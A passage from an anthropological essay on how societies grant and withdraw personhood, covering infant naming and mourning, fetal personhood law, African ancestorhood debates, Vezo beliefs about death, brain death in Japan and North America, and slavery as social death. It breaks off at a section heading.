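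There is less evidence about inheritance. A Tamang baby in Nepal belongs to no clan for its first three days, so it presumably has no claim then to anything that passes through the clan. A claim can also start before birth. English common law let a child inherit from a father who died during the pregnancy, provided the child was later born alive.

### Why people wait

Lancy's main explanation for delaying personhood is that babies often died. In the societies for which he found figures, between a fifth and a half of children died before the age of five. A family that has not yet accepted a baby as a person loses less when it dies, and some people give this as their reason for waiting. The Ayoreo of South America left sickly babies unnamed for weeks or months so that they would feel the loss less deeply. Waiting can also protect mothers from blame. The Fulani attribute some infant deaths to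 illnesses with supernatural causes and do not hold the mother personally responsible for them.

But infant mortality was high almost everywhere until recently, so it can't explain why the Netsilik waited four days and the Gusii six or seven years. It also doesn't determine how people treat a baby in the meantime. Hausa mothers in West Africa fear that witches or spirits will steal their babies, so they avoid praising them and may remark on how ugly they are. Beng mothers also fear losing their babies to another world, but they spend an hour every morning and evening making them beautiful, so that many people will want to hold them and the babies will want to stay.

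Beliefs about how souls join bodies explain these differences better. The Punan Bah of Borneo do not see a young child as fully human yet. They think that a newborn is little more than flesh, blood and bones, and that its soul moves in gradually. This belief makes adults gentler with young children, whom they never hit in case it scares the soul away.

Lancy also argues that delaying personhood leaves room for infanticide, since parents who kill a newborn are not killing a person. This fits the Korowai of New Guinea, who called newborns "demonic" and did not think that killing them was immoral. It fits the Tapirapé of Brazil less well. They buried a fourth child at birth and explained that they did not want to see hunger in their children's eyes, a reason that does not depend on denying that the baby is a person.

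People may sometimes deny that a child was a person only after they have decided to abandon it. In one account from the Dogon, people leave certain children in the bush, where the children are supposed to turn into snakes. If a child is gone the next day, they conclude that it was really an evil spirit, though a hyena could also have taken it.

### Muted mourning in north-east Brazil

Several of Lancy's own examples cast doubt on his view that short or private mourning is a sign that parents avoid becoming attached. When the unnamed Tonga baby died, the old women told its mother to hush her wailing because the baby was only a ghost, so she was evidently grieving. The Chippewa of North America frowned on weeping for a dead infant, for fear that the sorrow would pass to the next child, so some people presumably did weep. The Mapuche of Chile seem to have kept looking after their dead infants,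 burying them near the house because they thought it would be harder there for anything to turn them into demons.

The case anthropologists have argued about most in discussing how newborns become persons is north-east Brazil. In December 1964 Nancy Scheper-Hughes moved to Alto do Cruzeiro, a shantytown in the sugar-growing state of Pernambuco (Scheper-Hughes 2013, *No More Angel-Babies on the Alto*), where she worked as a medic. In *Death without Weeping*, she writes that she could easily save babies from dehydration with sugar, salt and water, but found it harder to enlist the help of mothers who thought a child was ill-fated and had come to see it as a "little winged angel" or a household guest.

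Scheper-Hughes argued that mothers who expected some of their children to die withdrew from the passive, sickly ones, making their deaths more likely. At first she called this selective neglect. Writing in New Internationalist (1994), she looked for a middle ground between sentimental ideas of motherhood and theories that poor mothers do not love their children. She noted that a mother's indifference did not always lead to death, and that a baby could win her back by showing a hidden "talent" for life.

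In 1988 Marilyn Nations and Linda-Anne Rebhun replied that mothers in the region did grieve, but that folk Catholicism gave them a reason not to cry. A dead infant became an angel, and its mother's tears would wet its wings and stop it from flying to heaven. In *Cumbered Cries* (2015), Nations also cites Ruthbeth Finerman's point that the mothers Scheper-Hughes described did bond with some of their children and cared for them well enough to keep them alive. For this study, Nations and her colleagues analysed 316 interviews about childhood death from the interior of Ceará, another north-eastern state, including 58 accounts by grieving mothers.

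These critics are right that a lack of tears proves little about grief. The young Javanese widower whom Geertz knew greeted everyone with a smile, and nobody would infer that he had not loved his wife. But Scheper-Hughes's claim about neglect rests on how mothers treated sick babies as well as how they behaved at funerals. Interviews from 2011 to 2013 in a different state, with women selected because they were grieving, can't show what happened in Alto do Cruzeiro in the 1960s. A mother might also stop trying to save a child and still mourn it. In *The Madness of Mothers*, Mayblin (2012) found people in the region debating whether motherhood makes a woman love her children at all.

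### The fetus in American law

Americans argue about the same threshold, but mostly about whether it comes before birth. A threshold before birth is historically unusual. The anthropology magazine Sapiens notes that in ancient Greek, Roman and Assyrian writings, fetuses and young infants mostly do not yet count as persons. *Conceiving the Anthropology of the Fetus* links the fetus as an "icon of life" (Morgan's phrase) to late twentieth-century reproductive politics.

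In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion and let each state regulate it, but did not decide whether a fetus is a person. In 2024 Alabama's supreme court ruled that frozen embryos were children under the state's wrongful death law, and the legislature quickly protected fertility clinics from the resulting lawsuits.

In 2025 and 2026, lawyers were still disputing whether a fetus is a legal person. Joshua Craddock, who has argued that the word "person" in the U.S. Constitution includes the unborn, published *Personhood After Dobbs* in 2025. Wendy Heipt and Julia Littell's critical *Fetal Personhood Creep* appeared the same year. Reingold, Heipt and Macías Ortega (2026) accept that a fetus has relational, moral and religious value, but deny that this gives it the full legal rights of a person.

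The anti-abortion group Live Action objects to any "gradual passage to personhood". It asks who decides when a fetus becomes one of us, and whether an infant or a disabled person would qualify. Among the Netsilik, a baby became a social person when it received a name, which would answer the first question. Few Americans on either side of the abortion debate would accept that answer, because whether killing a baby is murder would then depend on whether other people had named it.

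Some people base personhood on a fact about the fetus itself. An anthropologist explains in The Conversation's *What does it mean to be a person?* that some Christians point to the soul, which a being either has or lacks. Some philosophers hold that only a being with fairly advanced mental capacities has a serious right to life. Newborns lack these capacities too, and *Beyond infanticide* reports that several of these philosophers accept that infanticide may be permissible. The paper argues that their theories should be rejected because they would also permit even worse acts. A defender could avoid this result by granting infants standing on other grounds, such as their place in a family, as the Gusii seem to do for children who do not yet have sense.

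## Ancestors and the dead as members of the community

Among the Tallensi of northern Ghana, becoming a person takes a lifetime, and nobody can be sure that a man has succeeded until he is dead. Schnepel (1990), in *Corporations, Personhood, and Ritual in Tribal Society*, sets out the stages that Meyer Fortes distinguished. A baby is at first an appendage of its mother. The father then takes responsibility for both of them, and later the child comes under the authority of the head of the household. In the last stage, a man answers for himself outside the family. He still has to marry, have children, succeed to the positions open to him and die a proper death, which means dying naturally, not prematurely, and leaving descendants. Fortes's ideal of the complete person was an old man and lineage elder whom such a death has "qualified" to become an ancestor.

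A Tallensi man remains a legal minor while his father lives, even if he has children of his own. One young man had saved enough to buy two cows towards his wife's bride price, but he could not hand them over himself, because he would have claimed to be his father's equal by doing so. In some clans, a first-born son may not even look into his father's granary. At the end of the father's funeral rites, which can come two or three years after the death, the elders show the son inside the granary, and he takes his father's place.

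### Who becomes an ancestor

Fortes (1965), in *Some Reflections on Ancestor Worship in Africa*, defined an ancestor as a named, dead forebear with living descendants of the right kind. Among the Tallensi, the right kind of descendant is a son, who can make offerings to his dead father and, through him, to earlier generations. A man who leaves only daughters may become an ancestor of lesser importance to their sons. Fortes's definition is narrower than some peoples' usage, since Māori regard a river as an ancestor.

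A man's character does not affect whether he becomes an ancestor. Elders told Fortes repeatedly that a liar, an adulterer or a father who made his son's life miserable becomes an ancestor like any other if he leaves a son. One of Fortes's friends was a wise and kind man whom the chief trusted as a councillor, but people said he might never become an ancestor because he had no surviving sons.

The living mostly notice their ancestors when something goes wrong. If someone falls ill, divination may reveal that an ancestor is angry about a neglected offering, and the head of the family has to put things right. Ancestors demand service rather than virtue, so one who was a devoted father causes trouble just as a scoundrel does, and upright descendants are troubled as well as wicked ones. The Tallensi nevertheless hold that their ancestors act justly. Fortes thought ancestors punish more than they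 help because people see authority most clearly when a parent or chief gives orders and penalises disobedience.

The Ashanti, who trace descent through women, supplied further evidence that ancestorhood is a continuation of a person's authority rather than of the affection people felt for him. A father helps to bring up his children, who may remember him more fondly than their mother's brother. But the mother's brother belongs to their lineage and has legal authority in it, so he, rather than the father, may have a stool, the relic at which the lineage makes offerings, though normally only if he held office.

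Tallensi elders had much less to say about where the dead live. The Tallensi bury a wife among her husband's kin and ask her to join his ancestors, then hold a second funeral at her father's home and ask her to join her father's ancestors. The two funerals recognise her positions as wife and daughter but leave open what part of her survives. Fortes was sure that no Tallensi would accept that she has two souls.

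Later anthropologists became less confident about the lineages on which Fortes built his theory. McCall (1995) recounts in *Rethinking ancestors in Africa* that research had revealed so much migration and regrouping among African kin that most scholars turned from lineage theory to history in the 1970s, and ancestors became a marginal subject. Tsékénis also criticises Fortes for picturing society as adding relationships to an individual who already exists. In Batié, the Cameroonian chiefdom where Tsékénis worked, people say that a child consists of its parents' mixed "waters" or "bloods" from conception. These objections concern Fortes's idea of society and do not cast doubt on what the elders told him about sons.

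### Whether ancestors are just elders

Kopytoff (1971), in *Ancestors as Elders in Africa*, thought that Fortes was right to emphasise authority but wrong to keep the word "ancestor". The Suku of south-western Congo, whom Kopytoff studied, have no such word. They use *bambuta*, "the old ones", for all members of a lineage who are older than the speaker, alive or dead.

Before the communal hunts of the dry season, young Suku men ask middle-aged relatives for luck, and the middle-aged ask the old. The oldest men have no living elders to ask, so they go at night to a crossroads or the grave of someone older than themselves, and put mushrooms, wild roots and palm wine into a small hole. They can use any grave whose occupant was old enough, though most graves eventually become overgrown. They talk to the dead much as they would to a living elder, mixing apologies with complaints such as "Why do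 you not look after us properly?" They also tell the dead about marriages and new babies and ask for their approval.

Living elders have mystical powers too. An elder's curse removes the lineage's protection from a younger relative, leaving them open to misfortune, and only an older elder can lift it. Kopytoff concluded that if the Suku worship their dead elders, they must also worship their living ones. He then used dictionaries and ethnographies to compare terms in other Bantu languages, an African family that includes Zulu. In 12 of the 17 languages, one word can mean both "elder" and "ancestor". He called the insistence on separating elders from ancestors "an ethnocentric distortion of the African world view". In his account, a dead elder keeps the authority he had while alive and gains none by dying.

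Calhoun (1980), in *The Authority of Ancestors*, defended Fortes by arguing that a Tallensi ancestor is always a particular person, because he marks the point where one branch of a lineage separates from another. The Suku can use any suitable grave, but a Tallensi group can't replace its founder with another old man. Calhoun also argued that only the dead can have complete authority. Since they cannot act for themselves, any mistake must be the fault of the living people who interpreted their wishes.

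In *The authority of ancestors* (1982), an exchange of letters with Kopytoff and Malcolm Ruel, James Brain objected that the usual Bantu words for an ancestral spirit belong to a different noun class from the words for living people. Among the Luguru of Tanzania, an elder may have such a spirit but cannot be one until he dies. Kopytoff had already noted, in letters to the same journal in 1981, that the Luguru word also covers burial places, awesome places and unusually curious baboons. He thought that translating it as "ancestral spirit" meant starting from English. Noun classes are weak evidence, as the Ojibwe class that includes kettles shows. Shared words are weak evidence too, since English speakers can call both living and dead relatives "the old folks" without confusing them.

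Fortes's friend without sons is harder for Kopytoff's theory to explain. People revered him while he lived, but he stood to lose his place among them when he died. Among the Tallensi, then, death can change a man's standing even if he has lived a good life. The theory fits the Suku better, because they treat old age as enough for high standing. But Kopytoff acknowledged that even among the Suku, the dead know more and are more powerful than living elders.

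Ruel suggested a compromise based on the Bantu root *-kulu*, which appears in many words for elders and ancestors and is related to a verb meaning "to grow up". He proposed that elders and ancestors share what he called social growth, which people acquire over time through their relationships. Both are "grown persons", though the dead depend more on others to remember them.

### Menkiti and Gyekye

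Menkiti also thought of personhood as a kind of growth. In *Person and Community in African Traditional Thought* (1984), he argued that Western philosophers usually look for a feature that makes someone a person, such as reason or memory, whereas in African thought the community makes someone a person. In this view, a newborn is not yet a person. People become persons by learning the community's rules and meeting their obligations, so the old are generally more fully persons than the young, and some people fail to become persons.

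In Menkiti's account, the dead remain persons as long as their descendants remember them by name and make offerings to them. Once everyone who remembered them is gone, they join a nameless crowd and are no longer persons. Menkiti saw a symmetry with newborns, who do not yet have names. As further evidence, he noted that English speakers may call a baby "it" but not an adult, and that African funerals are short for children and elaborate for old people.

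The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye replied in the 1990s that Menkiti had confused being a person with being a good one. When the Akan, a group of peoples that includes the Ashanti, say that a cruel or selfish man is "not a person", they are condemning his conduct, which makes sense only if he is the kind of being that ought to behave better. Gyekye also argued that someone must already be a person to acquire virtues or a position, so these cannot be what makes him one. He thought an elaborate funeral showed how highly the community valued the dead person's achievements.

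Menkiti's defenders, including Polycarp Ikuenobe, answer that he was describing a moral ideal, and that a human being who falls short of it can still have rights. This explains the Akan insult. It fits Menkiti's account of the forgotten dead less well, because when their grandchildren die they lose their place in other people's lives, which is a change in their standing and not in their moral conduct.

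The Tallensi evidence also counts against treating Menkiti's theory as a description of African thought in general. A Tallensi man needs a son to become an ancestor, but he can be a scoundrel, so completing one's personhood is not a moral achievement among the Tallensi. In *On Personhood*, Jean and John Comaroff (2001) warn against contrasting a self-made Western individual with a communal African person, because African ideas are much more complicated.

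In 2018 Nompumelelo Zinhle Manzini argued that Menkiti's account of personhood as an achievement is biased against women, disabled people and queer people, because a community may expect its members to marry, have children and perform rituals in ways that some of them cannot or will not. This worry is reasonable, given that Fortes's complete person is a man with sons. In a 2020 book on bioethics, Motsamai Molefe separates moral achievement from moral status and bases moral status on a being's capacity to develop virtue. On this view, a healthy infant and a villain both have moral status, but it is less clear what status a human being who lacks the capacity has.

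### The Vezo experiments

Philosophers and ethnographers have mostly relied on what people say and do about the dead in general. Astuti and Harris (2008), in *Understanding Mortality and the Life of the Ancestors in Rural Madagascar*, instead asked people about particular deaths. They worked in Betania, a village of about 1,000 Vezo, who live by fishing on the island's west coast. Vezo ancestors impose taboos, expect people to tell them about journeys and new houses, and send illness when they are angry. In *Working for the dead*, Astuti describes how the living build tombs because the dead want clean, proper "houses". Vezo adults say that people become full persons, and wise enough to understand ancestors, only when they have children.

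In the first study, 56 children and adolescents aged 8 to 17 and 46 adults aged 19 to 71 heard a story about a man who had died. Half heard about Rampy, who caught malaria, received four injections in hospital and died three days later. The younger children also saw a picture of his corpse. The other half heard about Rapeto, who died with many of his grandchildren around him. They often dreamed of him, and his family was happy to have finished the work on his tomb. Astuti then asked whether 14 functions still worked now that Rampy was dead, or now that Rapeto was "over there at the tomb".

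Seven questions were about the body, such as whether the man's heart beat, his legs moved or a cut on his hand would heal. The other seven were about the mind, namely whether he saw, heard, felt hungry, felt cold, remembered where his house was, knew his wife's name and missed his children. The table gives the average number of functions people said had stopped, for both stories combined, and the percentage who said all 14 had stopped, for each story separately.

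| Answer | Ages 8–17 | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily functions stopped (out of 7) | 6.10 | 6.36 |
| Mental functions stopped (out of 7) | 5.22 | 4.25 |
| Seeing, hearing and hunger stopped (out of 3) | 2.40 | 2.14 |
| Knowing, remembering and missing stopped (out of 3) | 1.95 | 1.25 |
| Everything stopped, corpse story | 46% | 35% |
| Everything stopped, tomb story | 4% | 17% |

After the corpse story, people said on average that 12.1 of the 14 functions had stopped, compared with 9.9 after the tomb story. They were more willing to say that a dead man misses his children than that he feels hungry. When asked about the body, mind and spirit as wholes, 17 adults said that the body had stopped working but the mind had not, and none said the reverse. Twelve said that the mind had stopped but the spirit had not, and three said the reverse.

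The second study involved 18 five-year-olds and 16 seven-year-olds, who answered 28 similar questions about a dead man and a dead bird. On average, the seven-year-olds said that 22.4 functions had stopped, and they did not distinguish between body and mind. The five-year-olds averaged 14.2, about what they would have scored by guessing. Vezo adults were more likely than the children to say that mental functions continue. These results suggest the opposite of what some psychologists hold, which is that young children naturally expect minds to survive death and lose this expectation as they learn biology. But nobody told the seven-year-olds a story about a tomb, and the five-year-olds may have been too shy to show what they knew. Researchers have since asked similar questions in six populations.

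Astuti and Harris conclude that the Vezo have two conceptions of death, one biological and one ancestral, and that the situation determines which one people use. The experiment shows that different stories produced different answers, but it doesn't show whether any one person's answers change with the situation, because each participant heard only one story. The stories also differed in more than the corpse and the tomb. Rapeto was an elder with many grandchildren who dreamed of him, so some participants may have thought he was more likely than Rampy to be an ancestor.

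Even so, the results make it hard to say without qualification that the Vezo believe in life after death. A third of the adults who heard about Rampy said that everything had stopped, in a village where neglecting an ancestor can bring illness. Astuti, in *Ancestors and the afterlife*, adds that some Vezo do not hold the belief and that others interpret it in many different ways. An ethnographer who asked about the dead only at tombs would hear a more uniform doctrine than people use elsewhere. The people who build the tombs may still be sincere, since they may believe in the ancestors while dealing with them and not think about them at other times.

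Astuti had seen people change their approach in this way during funerals. Those who prepare a corpse wash it in cold water and pull hard at its tangled hair, because it cannot feel anything. Just before the coffin is closed, relatives stand the dead person's children in front of it, tell them to look at their parent, and order them never to call the parent's name again. The children are not allowed to go with the coffin to the cemetery, in case the dead parent refuses to let them come back.

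## Brain death in Japan and when a person ends

A patient in intensive care can have warm skin and a beating heart and still be legally dead, if doctors have diagnosed brain death. Americans accepted this diagnosis with little public argument, but in Japan it caused decades of dispute, and Japanese law still treats brain death as death only for organ donors. Much of the evidence on this difference comes from Margaret Lock, a Canadian anthropologist who spent about ten years comparing Japan with North America.

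### What doctors diagnose

Before artificial ventilators came into use in the 1950s, brain death could last only a few minutes. An accident or a stroke may make the brain swell until blood no longer reaches it. The whole brain then stops working, including the brain stem, which drives breathing. If a ventilator pushes air into the lungs, the heart can go on beating for hours or days, and sometimes much longer. *On dying twice* (Lock, Young and Cambrosio, 2000) describes such patients as "both alive and dead". Brain death differs from a vegetative state, in which the brain stem still works and the patient can usually breathe unaided.

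To diagnose brain death, Japanese doctors look for deep coma, fixed and dilated pupils, no brain-stem reflexes, no electrical activity in the brain and no breathing without the ventilator. Two doctors not involved in the transplant check all five signs, then repeat the tests at least six hours later. To test breathing, they briefly disconnect the ventilator and watch. This can lower the patient's blood pressure or even stop the heart, so in November 2026 the health ministry proposed testing adults' breathing once instead of twice, according to 日本時事新聞's *脳死判定の無呼吸テスト、成人は2回から1回に 厚労省が省令案、2027年4月施行* (2026). Experts advising the ministry also said that relatives who watch the test worry that the patient is suffering.

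### How brain death became death in the United States

In 1967 a surgeon in South Africa transplanted a human heart. Doctors at the time pronounced people dead only once the heart had stopped, but a heart deteriorates quickly without blood. Lock (1997), in *Culture, Technology and the New Death*, describes how a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed in 1968 that doctors could declare a patient dead if the patient was in an irreversible coma and had what the committee called brain death syndrome. The committee argued that patients sustained by machines were a burden on families and hospitals, and that the old criteria could cause controversy over obtaining organs. These are reasons for wanting the law to count such patients as dead, but they don't show that the patients are dead.

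Some families went to court, and in a 1972 Virginia case, relatives of a heart donor claimed that the transplant surgeons had caused his death. The jury sided with the surgeons. A presidential commission then recommended a model law, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, which most states adopted in the 1980s. *Socially Situated Brain Death* explains that, under the act, a person is dead after the irreversible loss either of circulation and breathing or of "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Patients in a vegetative state do not meet the second condition.

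### From the Wada transplant to the law of 1997

In 1968 the surgeon Juro Wada performed Japan's first heart transplant, in Sapporo. Newspapers praised him at first, but the recipient died after two and a half months, and critics began to doubt that the donor had been brain-dead or that the recipient had needed a new heart. Wada faced a murder investigation, which ended after several years without a conviction. In 1991 the head of the Japan Medical Association told a government committee that someone had tampered with the recipient's removed heart, possibly to make it look more diseased.

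Other scandals followed. Surgeons at one university hospital took organs from a young woman with a mental disability, although neither she nor her parents had agreed. At another hospital, a family consented to donate a relative's kidneys without knowing that his heart was still beating. The surgeon said it hadn't occurred to him to tell them. In Osaka, television viewers watched police enter a hospital to stop doctors from removing the liver of a brain-dead man who had left written consent.

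The Japan Medical Association accepted brain death in 1988, but psychiatrists and neurologists feared that doctors would start declaring disabled people dead for their organs. The national bar association also opposed recognising brain death. A cabinet committee failed to reach a consensus in 1992, but its majority recommended recognition.

In 1997 parliament passed a compromise under which brain death counted as death only if the patient had agreed in writing to donate organs and the family did not object. For everyone else, death still came when the heart and lungs stopped. Morioka (2001), in *Reconsidering Brain Death*, calls the law unique because it lets people choose between two kinds of death. Two patients could have the same injury, yet the one with a donor card could be legally dead while the other was legally alive. Their legal standing would differ because of what they and their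 families had decided, not because of any difference between their minds.

Japan's parliament revised the organ transplant law in 2009. From 2010, families could consent to donation for patients who had left no instructions, and children could become donors. Families could still overrule a patient who had agreed to donate, and brain death still counted as death only for donors (Kato 2013, *Conscience in health care and the definitions of death*).

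By the end of March 2026, 1,336 people had donated organs after brain death in Japan. The 155 donors in the last twelve months were a record, but the number is still low. South Korea has less than half of Japan's population, and its latest count was 394 (Hwang 2026, *Number of organ donors rises for first time in 3 years*). South Korea, like Japan, requires doctors to test patients twice and record their brain activity, so strict testing does not explain the gap.

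### Where the person is

For *Twice Dead* (2002), Lock interviewed 42 doctors, eight nurses and 27 members of the public in Japan, and 72 doctors and eight nurses in Canada and the United States. She also spoke to donor families and organ recipients, and spent time in six North American intensive care units.

The North American clinicians generally thought a person depends on a working brain. They were confident that a brain-dead patient would never regain consciousness, so they considered the person gone. But many did not think the warm body on the ventilator was simply dead. Lock cites other researchers who noticed that hospital staff and journalists often say a brain-dead patient "dies" when someone switches off the machine, as if the patient were not already dead. The New Yorker (2001) described an American family wondering about the moment when someone would pull the plug. With an organ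 donor there is no such moment, because the ventilator keeps running until the surgeon removes the organs.

These doctors and nurses could take part in transplants because they believed no person was left to harm, even if they were unsure whether the body was dead. That belief concerns minds, whereas Japanese opponents of brain death often based their case on relationships.

*Contesting the Natural in Japan* (Lock, 1995) discusses several Japanese writers who hold that death is a process and that social death comes later than biological death. In Buddhist tradition, the spirit stays near the living for 49 days and then takes many years to become an ancestor. Relatives offer food to the dead and talk to their photographs at a household altar. Death changes a person's place in the family without ending it, as in the African communities that make offerings to their dead. More than half of the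 25 people in Lock's early interviews said they had a duty to treat a relative's body with respect and follow Buddhist ritual, though not all of them were believers.

The anthropologist Emiko Namihira found similar attitudes in accounts by relatives of people who died in a 1985 plane crash. They wanted the bodies returned complete so that the spirits would not suffer. Namihira also pointed out that Japanese has separate words for a corpse (*shitai*) and for the body of the speaker's relative (*itai*).

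Some opponents also questioned why the brain should matter so much. Japanese tradition places the *kokoro*, a person's emotional and spiritual centre, in the chest. The philosopher Takeshi Umehara blamed Descartes for making the brain the centre of the living person. Morioka suggested thinking of a brain-dead person as the centre of a network of relationships with family and medical staff, which would make brain death a social matter as well as a clinical one.

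The relationships that make someone a father or a wife survive both the loss of the brain and the stopping of the heart, yet most Japanese people accept that someone whose heart has stopped for good is dead. So even if a person consists partly of relationships, that doesn't establish that death comes at one moment and not the other. It is a better reason to let the family influence the timing. In Japan, families decide when the staff turn off the ventilator, as Lock explains in McGill Reporter's *Cultural concepts of brain death and transplants* (2002).

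In 1991 the immunologist Tomio Tada dramatised the dispute for the traditional Noh theatre. A doctor takes the heart of an unconscious fisherman to save a rich man's daughter. The fisherman's spirit, which remembers the sound of the cutting, cannot tell whether it is alive or dead, and the young woman cannot rid herself of guilt. Tada made the doctor a foreigner and said he was thinking of Wada, who had trained in America.

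The play is good evidence of what could move a Japanese audience, but poor evidence of why someone refuses to donate. Lock herself warned that no research had shown how ideas about the body affected the debate. She thought social scientists might have invented the relational Japanese person to explain how Japan differs from the West.

### Culture and its rivals

Kato reports several doubts about the cultural explanation. One is that the Japanese cremate their dead, which seems inconsistent with special reverence for the body. This objection is not very strong, because a family may want the body whole for the funeral and still burn it afterwards. A better one is that Shinto and Japanese Buddhism give few clear instructions about medical care. Lock adds that Buddhists have often praised organ donation as generous.

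Opinion polls do not show a large difference between Japan and other countries. In a 1991 poll, 51 per cent of Japanese men and 39 per cent of women accepted brain death as the end of life, while 55 per cent of all respondents approved of transplants from brain-dead donors. Some people evidently approved of transplants from donors they did not think were dead. Morioka estimates that between 20 and 40 per cent of people in every country doubt the idea of brain death. By 2002, about half of both Americans and Japanese said they were willing to donate their own organs.

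Distrust of doctors explains part of the delay. Opponents of brain death repeatedly told pollsters that they did not trust the medical profession, and the Wada case had given them good reason. But many Americans in a 1985 Gallup poll also worried that doctors might declare them dead too soon if they signed a donor card. Distrust may have had more effect in Japan because lawyers, police and some doctors raised it publicly before transplants became routine.

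The rules on consent also matter. *In-hospital systems for organ donation after brain death in Japan* reports 86 donors in the nearly thirteen years before the revised law took effect, and 843 who donated with family consent alone between then and the end of 2024. Japanese ideas about the body are very unlikely to have changed that quickly. However, Kato noted that the total number of deceased donors stayed about the same in the first years after the revision, so some of the new donors might otherwise have donated after their hearts had stopped.

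Recent figures show where Japan loses possible donors. They come from the health ministry's papers, which 日本時事新聞's *脳死とされうる6466人、臓器提供は144人 厚労省委員会が11日に提供体制を審議* (2026) summarises.

| Stage, 2025 | Patients |
|---|---|
| Doctors thought the patient might be brain-dead | 6,466 |
| Staff asked the family whether they wanted to hear about donation | 1,082 |
| The hospital contacted the national transplant network | 447 |
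| The network judged the patient medically suitable | 261 |
| A coordinator explained donation to the family | 218 |
| The patient became a donor | 144 |

Most potential organ donations were lost before anyone asked the family. Of the 922 eligible hospitals, only about half had the necessary arrangements, and many of the rest lacked staff or a doctor able to diagnose brain death. When a coordinator explained donation to the family, about two-thirds of cases led to a donation, though these families had already said they wanted to hear more.

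So the low number of donors is weak evidence of what most Japanese people think a person is. Culture may still affect whether doctors raise donation with families, since a doctor who expects a family to be upset may avoid the subject. It also seems to have influenced the law, which allows relatives to overrule the patient. But South Korea also has a Confucian tradition of respect for parents' bodies, and it has far more donors per head.

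### Disputes in North America

Americans have disagreed about brain death as well, but mostly in hospitals, courts and professional journals. New York requires hospitals to make reasonable accommodations for religious or moral objections. New Jersey went further in 1991, when it exempted people with religious objections from the brain-based criterion. Some Orthodox Jews, for example, hold that a person is alive while the heart beats. In Japan, brain death counts as death only if the patient is to become a donor, and nobody has to give a religious reason for refusing. In Canada, The Walrus reports, two Toronto-area families won temporary court orders that kept relatives on ventilators after doctors had declared them brain-dead.

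Doctors and philosophers also disagree about why brain death should count as death. Two traditional reasons were that the body no longer works as an integrated whole and that the heart will soon stop. The bioethicist John Lantos recalls that the President's Council on Bioethics found problems with these reasons but still accepted the diagnosis. Some brain-dead bodies have survived for months, and a few have carried pregnancies long enough for doctors to deliver healthy babies. These facts are compatible with the view that a person ends when consciousness is lost for good, but they are harder to reconcile with the view that the whole organism has died.

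The American law requires the loss of all brain functions, but in some patients diagnosed as brain-dead by the standard tests, part of the brain still regulates hormones. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, tried to revise the law but paused in 2023 because its members and advisers could not agree. Some wanted the law to match the tests, while others wanted stricter tests or a right to refuse them.

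Jahi McMath's case had already exposed the disagreement. In December 2013 McMath, a 13-year-old girl in Oakland, California, bled heavily after throat surgery and her heart stopped. Doctors declared her brain-dead, but her family refused to accept that she had died and moved her to New Jersey, where the religious exemption allowed her to stay on a ventilator. She went through puberty there, and the neurologist Alan Shewmon concluded from videos that she sometimes responded to her mother's requests. Her heart stopped for good in June 2018. Her California death certificate gives the date of death as 12 December 2013, and her New Jersey certificate gives 22 June 2018.

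## Slavery and exclusion from personhood

In *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), the sociologist Orlando Patterson applied the phrase "social death" to people who were alive and conscious. In his account, the society around a slave treated the slave as having no place in it except through a master. By contrast, some of the Japanese writers whom Lock discusses think that a person's social death comes after the biological one.

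Patterson started from the anthropologist George Murdock's list of 186 world cultures. According to The New York Review of Books, he picked out 66 slaveholding societies with enough historical or ethnographic evidence, coded their features and analysed them statistically. He defined slavery as the permanent, violent domination of people who are natally alienated and generally without honour. Natal alienation is the loss of recognised ties to one's ancestors and descendants. He left ownership out of the definition because he thought it did not set slaves apart. Football clubs, for example, can sell players who are not considered slaves.

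### How a society makes a slave

In Patterson's view, slavery originated as a substitute for death. A victorious army could kill its prisoners, so a prisoner it spared owed his life to his captor. Roman jurists derived *servus*, "slave", from a verb meaning "to save", because generals sold captives instead of killing them. The etymology is doubtful, but it shows how the jurists justified enslaving captives. Other slaves had belonged to the community but lost their place through crime, debt or destitution.

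The new owner then cut the slave off from his earlier life, often by renaming him. Olaudah Equiano, whom a British naval officer bought in the 1750s, recalled in his autobiography that he would not answer to Gustavus Vassa, the name of a Swedish king, until the officer forced him to by cuffing him. Owners also marked slaves with brands, tattoos or collars, and Patterson found that many unconnected societies shaved slaves' heads.

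In the American South, an enslaved woman's child belonged to whoever owned her. The law did not recognise slaves' marriages or give parents custody, so an owner could sell a husband, a wife and a child to three different buyers. Enslaved people usually knew who their relatives were, but no court would enforce a claim based on kinship. Among people like the Tallensi, who require a son for ancestorhood, losing a son in this way would also prevent a parent from becoming an ancestor after death.

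Patterson's requirement that slaves be dishonoured is harder to apply. An Ottoman grand vizier who had entered the sultan's service as a slave could command armies, and his contemporaries treated him with respect. Patterson still counted such men as slaves because their power belonged to the sultan, who could take it back at any time. This argument preserves his definition, but it requires separating honour from the respect that people actually show.

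Patterson saw manumission, the freeing of a slave, as a passage from social death back to social life. Slaves often paid for their freedom, which is puzzling because whatever a slave saved already legally belonged to his master. Patterson argued that the master gave freedom as a gift and the slave's payment was a gift in return, so the freed slave still owed the master gratitude.

One Roman form of manumission was a staged lawsuit. Someone touched the slave with a rod before a magistrate and claimed he was free, the master did not contest it, and the magistrate declared him free. The freedman normally became a citizen and took his former master's family name, so Cicero's secretary Tiro became Marcus Tullius Tiro. Inscriptions identified a freedman by his former owner's name, in the place where a freeborn Roman's father would be named. His former owner became his patron, but the law still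 did not recognize his parents. Any children he later had in a lawful marriage did have a legal father, so natal alienation ended with their generation.

### Outsiders becoming kin in Africa

*Slavery in Africa* (Miers and Kopytoff 1977) argues that African slavery was a means of bringing outsiders into kin groups. A slave arrived as a stranger without relatives. Over a lifetime, or more often over several generations, marriage and birth gave the slave's family more ties, until little distinguished them from everyone else. The historian Penningroth explains that, in this model, Africans saw slavery as belonging to a master instead of belonging in society, not as the opposite of autonomy. Penningroth contrasts this with a second model, in which the slave was "anti-kin", property that no family could ever truly assimilate.

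Evidence from the Ashanti gives some support to both models. Descent there runs through women, so a man had less influence over his own sons than over his sisters' children. The Memory Bank's *Between slavery and emancipation in West Africa* describes slavery as one way for some men to increase their power. A slave woman had no recognised kin, and so no brothers with a claim to her children, which meant that a man who had children by her could keep them in his own household and following.

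The Ashanti also had a rule against revealing another person's origins. It protected the descendants of slaves, which suggests that people still remembered whose ancestors had been slaves. *Slavery and the Early State in Africa* adds that early rulers relied on slaves because slaves were powerless and could not compete with them.

Miers and Kopytoff described what could happen to a captive's family over several generations, while Patterson described the person who had just lost everything. A captive's great-grandchildren might become full members of a lineage even though the captive had died without a claim on anyone.

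### Brown's objection

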